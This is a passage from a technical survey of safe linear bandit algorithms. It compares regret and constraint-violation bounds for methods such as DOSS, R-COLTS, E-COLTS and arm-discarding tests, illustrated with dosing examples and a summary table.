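With 10,000 rounds, κ is 0.01, and the best dose is about 0.505 if a is the smaller value and 0.495 if it is the larger. In the first case, a dose below the midpoint loses at least 0.005 per round. In the second, a dose above the midpoint exceeds the limit by at least 0.0025 per round. The learner needs on the order of 1/κ² = 10,000 observations to tell the two values apart, which is as many as there are rounds.

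With normally distributed noise of variance 1, Pinsker's inequality implies that either the expected regret in the first case or the expected violation in the second is at least √T/12, which is about 8 for T = 10,000 rounds.

The bound holds even though the zero dose has a slack of 1/4 and the problem looks easy by the usual standards. The other natural candidates for the best dose are 0, which loses about half a unit of reward, and 1, which exceeds the limit by about a quarter. A learner that knew the constraint would have only logarithmic regret.

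The theorem guarantees that a hard problem exists for each algorithm, but other problems may be easier. The hard problem in the proof depends on T. The theorem bounds only the larger of the two quantities, so an algorithm may keep one of them far below √T.

The difficulty comes from locating a boundary within a continuous range. A learner with a finite list of actions can eventually identify the best one exactly, and Chen and colleagues show that regret and violation are then both of order d²(log T)²/g. Each wrong action has a reward shortfall and an excess over the limit, and g is the smallest value, over all wrong actions, of the larger of these two. A surgeon choosing among separate operations could use this method, although the operations cannot be mixed.

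### Logarithmic regret on polytopes

If the action set is a polytope, a region with flat sides and corners, the best safe action is typically a corner where d constraints meet, some known in advance and others not. An earlier version of *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes*, by Chen and colleagues, shows that the learner can quickly find out which constraints meet at the best corner, though it can never learn the corner's exact position. In that version, the algorithm is called DOSLB.

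In their example, an action is a pair (x₁, x₂) with reward x₁ + 2x₂. The learner knows that x₁ ≥ x₂, x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≥ 0, but must learn the constraint x₂ ≤ 1/2. The best action is (1, 1/2), with a reward of 2.

Consider the wrong corner at (1/2, 1/2), where the unknown constraint meets x₁ = x₂. Its reward is 1.5. Let ρ be the largest possible error in the round, or twice the confidence width. The learner may believe the unknown limit to be as high as 1/2 + ρ, which moves this corner to (1/2 + ρ, 1/2 + ρ) and raises its reward to 1.5 + 3ρ. An optimistic learner plays an action only if its reward is at least 2 − ρ, so

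1.5 + 3ρ ≥ 2 − ρ, or ρ ≥ 1/8.

The corner at (1, 1) has a higher reward but exceeds the limit by 1/2. The learner can mistake it for a safe action only while ρ is at least 1/2.

Each wrong corner has a minimum error of this kind. The smallest of these minimums, Ξ, is 1/8 in this example. The learner can play a wrong corner only in rounds where ρ is at least Ξ. Since the squared errors sum to about d² up to logarithms, there are at most about d²/Ξ² such rounds, and their total regret is at most about d²/Ξ.

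In all other rounds, the learner plays its own version of the right corner. It is optimistic about the unknown constraint, so it places this corner slightly too far out, at (1, 0.52) for instance. That action is unsafe but earns at least as much as the best safe one, and so adds nothing to the regret. The totals are

regret of order d²(log T)²/Ξ and violation of order d√T, up to logarithms.

This is consistent with the lower bound, because the learner takes almost all of the unavoidable error as violation. If excesses of up to ε are harmless, the remaining violation is also of order (log T)², with the smaller of ε and Ξ in the denominator. This bound holds for every ε at once, so the learner doesn't need to know ε.

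The result requires a unique best action, and any d constraints at the best corner must be linearly independent. It also replaces one problem-dependent quantity with another, Ξ, which measures how hard the corners are to tell apart. Chen and colleagues prove that the factor 1/Ξ is unavoidable in general.

They tested the algorithm on this example in 30 runs of 10,000 rounds each, with noise of variance 0.1. Its regret was essentially zero in most runs and reached about 100 in rare ones. In most runs, it played wrong corners fewer than 100 times. The total cost exceeded the total allowed by about 800, or 0.08 per round.

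Safe-LTS, which started from (0, 0) with a slack of 1/2, never broke the constraint but had an average regret of more than 7,000. Its actions stayed about 0.3 below the limit on average. In this example, the soft method gained roughly 0.7 of reward per round by going 0.08 over the limit of 0.5. Whether that is a good trade depends on the application, and these numbers come from one small example, so they may not be typical.

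### R-COLTS: repeated sampling

Because DOSS is NP-hard to run, Gangrade and Saligrama developed two faster alternatives based on the coupled noise of S-COLTS.

The first alternative, R-COLTS (resampling COLTS), draws many noise vectors in each round. For each one, it finds the best action under the noisy rewards and noisy constraints. It then plays the action from the draw with the highest noisy reward.

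With enough draws, this rule is almost as optimistic as DOSS. Each draw has at least about a one-in-four chance of making x* look both safe and at least as rewarding as it really is. The best value under such a draw is at least the true reward of x*, and R-COLTS needs only one such draw because it takes the highest value over all draws.

The number of draws in round t is about 4·log(2t²/δ), which keeps the total probability of failure over all rounds small. With δ = 0.01, that is 78 draws in round 1,000 and 133 in round one million. Each draw requires solving one linear program if the action set is a polytope, so a round takes far less computation than with the simplified version of DOSS in the earlier ten-dimensional example.

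Regret and violation are both of order d^(3/2)·√T, with the same extra factor of √d as for S-COLTS.

R-COLTS requires only that a safe action exists, even one with zero slack. If the clinic's limit were 0.2, one unit of A would be the only safe regimen and would lie exactly on the boundary. A hard-constrained learner could not explore nearby regimens, but the R-COLTS guarantee would not change.

Gangrade and Saligrama simulated a problem with nine dimensions and nine unknown constraints over 50,000 rounds, using much less noise than the theory requires. With a single draw per round, the median regret over 100 runs was about 600, but the total violation was about 3,300, an average excess of 0.066 per round over a limit of 0.27. One or two extra draws per round reduced regret substantially and increased violation slightly, which fits the optimistic rule's tendency to favor reward over safety.

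### E-COLTS: forced exploration

The second alternative, E-COLTS (exploratory COLTS), draws only one noise vector per round. A single draw may make every action look unsafe, which leaves the learner with nothing to play. E-COLTS prevents this by exploring a fixed set of widely spaced actions in rotation. The number of exploration rounds in the first t rounds is proportional to √t, so exploration does not change how regret and violation grow with T.

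The method requires a positive Slater constant, but the learner does not have to know which action has positive slack. Write Γ(a) for the slack of an action a and Δ(a) for its reward gap. The violation is of order d^(3/2)·√T, and the regret is at most of order

min over a of [(1 + Δ(a)/Γ(a))·d^(3/2)·√T + d/Γ(a)⁴],

where the minimum runs over all actions with positive slack.

The first term has the same form as the bound for S-COLTS, with a in place of the known safe action. The bound for E-COLTS holds for every choice of a, so it can be minimized over a, whereas S-COLTS has to use the action it was given. The algorithm never computes this minimum, which is only part of the analysis. Once the learner has explored enough for a to look safe under every likely draw, the proof can compare the played actions with mixtures that contain a.

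The clinic would get the factor of about 2.8 that corresponds to one unit of A, without knowing to use that regimen.

The mix of 0.2 units of A and 0.8 units of B from the previous section has the same factor as one unit of A, because the slack and the reward gap shrink in proportion as the regimen moves from one unit of A to the best regimen. The second term of the bound is much smaller for one unit of A, which has more slack. 1/Γ(a)⁴ is about 120 for one unit of A and 77,000 for the mix.

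The fourth power arises because the learner explores in only about √t of the first t rounds, so the confidence widths shrink only like 1/t^(1/4). The width of a has to fall below a fraction of Γ(a), which takes about 1/Γ(a)⁴ rounds. A learner that repeats a known safe action needs only about 1/s² rounds, because every repetition reduces the relevant width.

This start-up term may be larger because of the dimension d. Gangrade and Saligrama write it as d/Γ(a)⁴ in their summary, but their full theorem has d³/Γ(a)⁴ and a further factor that depends on the shape of the action set. The larger power of d comes from the size of the noise and the confidence radius.

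If the largest slack of any action, Γ, is 0.02, 1/Γ⁴ is more than six million, and the bound is not useful for shorter runs. If Γ is zero, there is no regret guarantee. R-COLTS avoids both problems but needs more computation. Gangrade and Saligrama expect forced exploration to be mostly unnecessary in practice and recommend using it only when a draw leaves no action that looks safe, but they have no proof that this works.

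### When violations have to stop

In the two-arm problem from the lower-bound section, a learner must accept some violation to avoid regret of order √T/s. This violation is the same for every slack, but ruling it out loses more reward as the slack shrinks. A method that makes violations stop has to give up this reward.

In *An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2021) give an algorithm that eliminates any excess in *total* cost after a fixed number of rounds. The learner keeps a running debt for each of m constraints. After every round, it adds the cost minus the limit, plus a small margin, and resets the debt to zero if the result is negative. It then chooses the action with the highest optimistic reward minus a cost penalty that grows with the debt.

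In round t, the learner aims below the limit by a margin proportional to 1/√t. Over T rounds, these margins add up to an amount proportional to √T, which eventually more than offsets the learner's early excess over the limit.

Aiming below the limit costs reward. Let Γ be the Slater constant, which here means the largest slack of any policy. A policy can gain a margin of ε by giving a weight of ε/Γ to the policy with the most slack, which loses at most ε/Γ of reward if rewards lie between 0 and 1. Summed over T rounds, the loss is of order √T/Γ. The full regret bound is of order

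(m^(3/4)/Γ + d)·√T,

plus a constant of order m³/Γ³. The total cost is within the limit after at most about m⁴/Γ² + m³/Γ⁴ rounds, a number that does not depend on T.

This guarantee keeps the expected total cost up to round t at or below τt for every sufficiently large t, but it does not ensure that each round is safe. A safe round can offset an unsafe one, even late in the run, so the total violation, counted without such offsets, could grow in proportion to T.

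The constants are also large. With one constraint, the explicit bound reaches zero after about a million rounds for Γ = 0.3, 26 million for Γ = 0.1 and six billion for Γ = 0.02. In Liu and colleagues' simulation based on data from hospital wards, the excess disappeared after 32 to 54 rounds, depending on the type of constraint. They used different values for the margin and the penalty than the bound does, so the simulation shows that the method can work quickly but does not test the bound.

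The learner must know a positive lower bound on Γ, because the penalty depends on it. In the main version, the learner also sees the current cost of every action before choosing. If costs are linear and the learner sees them only after choosing, the regret is of order d√T/Γ plus d⁴/Γ³. The waiting time then grows with T, as d²(log T)²/Γ⁴.

To stop violations in each round, the learner can first search for a safe action and then use S-COLTS, as in the previous section. The regret again contains a factor of 1/Γ.

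### Discarding unsafe arms

With a finite number of unrelated arms, a learner can try every arm and permanently drop those that turn out to be unsafe. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, study arms where each use either causes damage or does not. If no risk of damage is acceptable, the learner drops an arm the first time it causes damage.

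This rule never drops a safe arm, and it lets each unsafe arm cause damage at most once. An arm that causes damage with probability p lasts for 1/p uses on average, so the expected number of unsafe uses is at most the sum of 1/p over the unsafe arms. For example, an arm with a 1% risk may last for 100 uses.

Suppose five of ten arms are unsafe, and each unsafe arm causes damage at least 10% of the time. If the learner picks at random among the arms it has not ruled out, then on average it finds all five within about 140 rounds and uses an unsafe arm in at most 50 of them.

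If some damage is acceptable, a single bad outcome is only weak evidence that an arm is too risky. In *Learning to be safe, in finite time*, Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020) use a sequential probability ratio test for each arm. The test compares the likelihood of the arm's record if its risk is at the limit with the likelihood if its risk is lower by a chosen margin ε. The learner drops the arm once the first likelihood is at least 1/α times the second.

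On average, each unsafe arm is then gone after at most

1 + log(1/α)/D

uses, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two risk levels. The learner keeps an average of at least 1 − α of the arms that are safe by a margin of at least ε.

With a risk limit of 10%, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the bound is about 112 uses per unsafe arm. Reducing ε to 0.02 raises the bound to about 910. The slack affects the bound through ε, because D is roughly proportional to ε² when ε is small.

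The number of unsafe uses can stay finite because the learner is allowed to drop good arms. The test may drop a safe arm whose slack is below ε, and it is certain to eventually drop an arm exactly at the limit. If the best arm is close to the limit, the learner may drop it and lose reward in every later round. Castellano and colleagues therefore bound the number of unsafe uses but not the regret. In their simulation with 1,000 arms, the average number of unsafe uses and the share of safe arms both levelled off. Larger values of ε and α gave fewer unsafe uses but also left fewer safe arms.

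### Comparing the methods

The next table leaves out logarithms except in the regret for polytopes and in the last row. Γ is the largest available slack, m is the number of constraints, s is the slack of the known safe action, and Δ₀ is that action's reward gap.

| Method | What must be known | Regret | Violation | Dependence on slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOSS | That a safe action exists | d√T | d√T | None |
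| DOSS on a polytope | The same, plus a unique best corner with independent constraints | d²(log T)²/Ξ | d√T | None, but regret depends on the corner gap Ξ |
| R-COLTS | That a safe action exists | d^(3/2)·√T | d^(3/2)·√T | None |
| E-COLTS | That some action has positive slack | min over a of [(1 + Δ(a)/Γ(a))·d^(3/2)·√T + d/Γ(a)⁴] | d^(3/2)·√T | Ratio for the best choice of a, plus a start-up cost |
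| Liu and colleagues | A positive lower bound on Γ | (m^(3/4)/Γ + d)·√T | Expected total cost within the limit after about m⁴/Γ² + m³/Γ⁴ rounds, but no per-round guarantee | 1/Γ in regret |
| Search, then S-COLTS | No safe action in advance, but one with positive slack must exist | d^(3/2)·√T/Γ | d³/Γ in total | 1/Γ in both |
| S-COLTS | A safe action with positive slack | (1 + Δ₀/s)·d^(3/2)·√T | 0 | Δ₀/s |
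| Discarding unsafe arms | The risk limit, with α and ε chosen in advance | No bound | At most 1 + log(1/α)/D expected uses of each unsafe arm | May drop safe arms with slack below ε |
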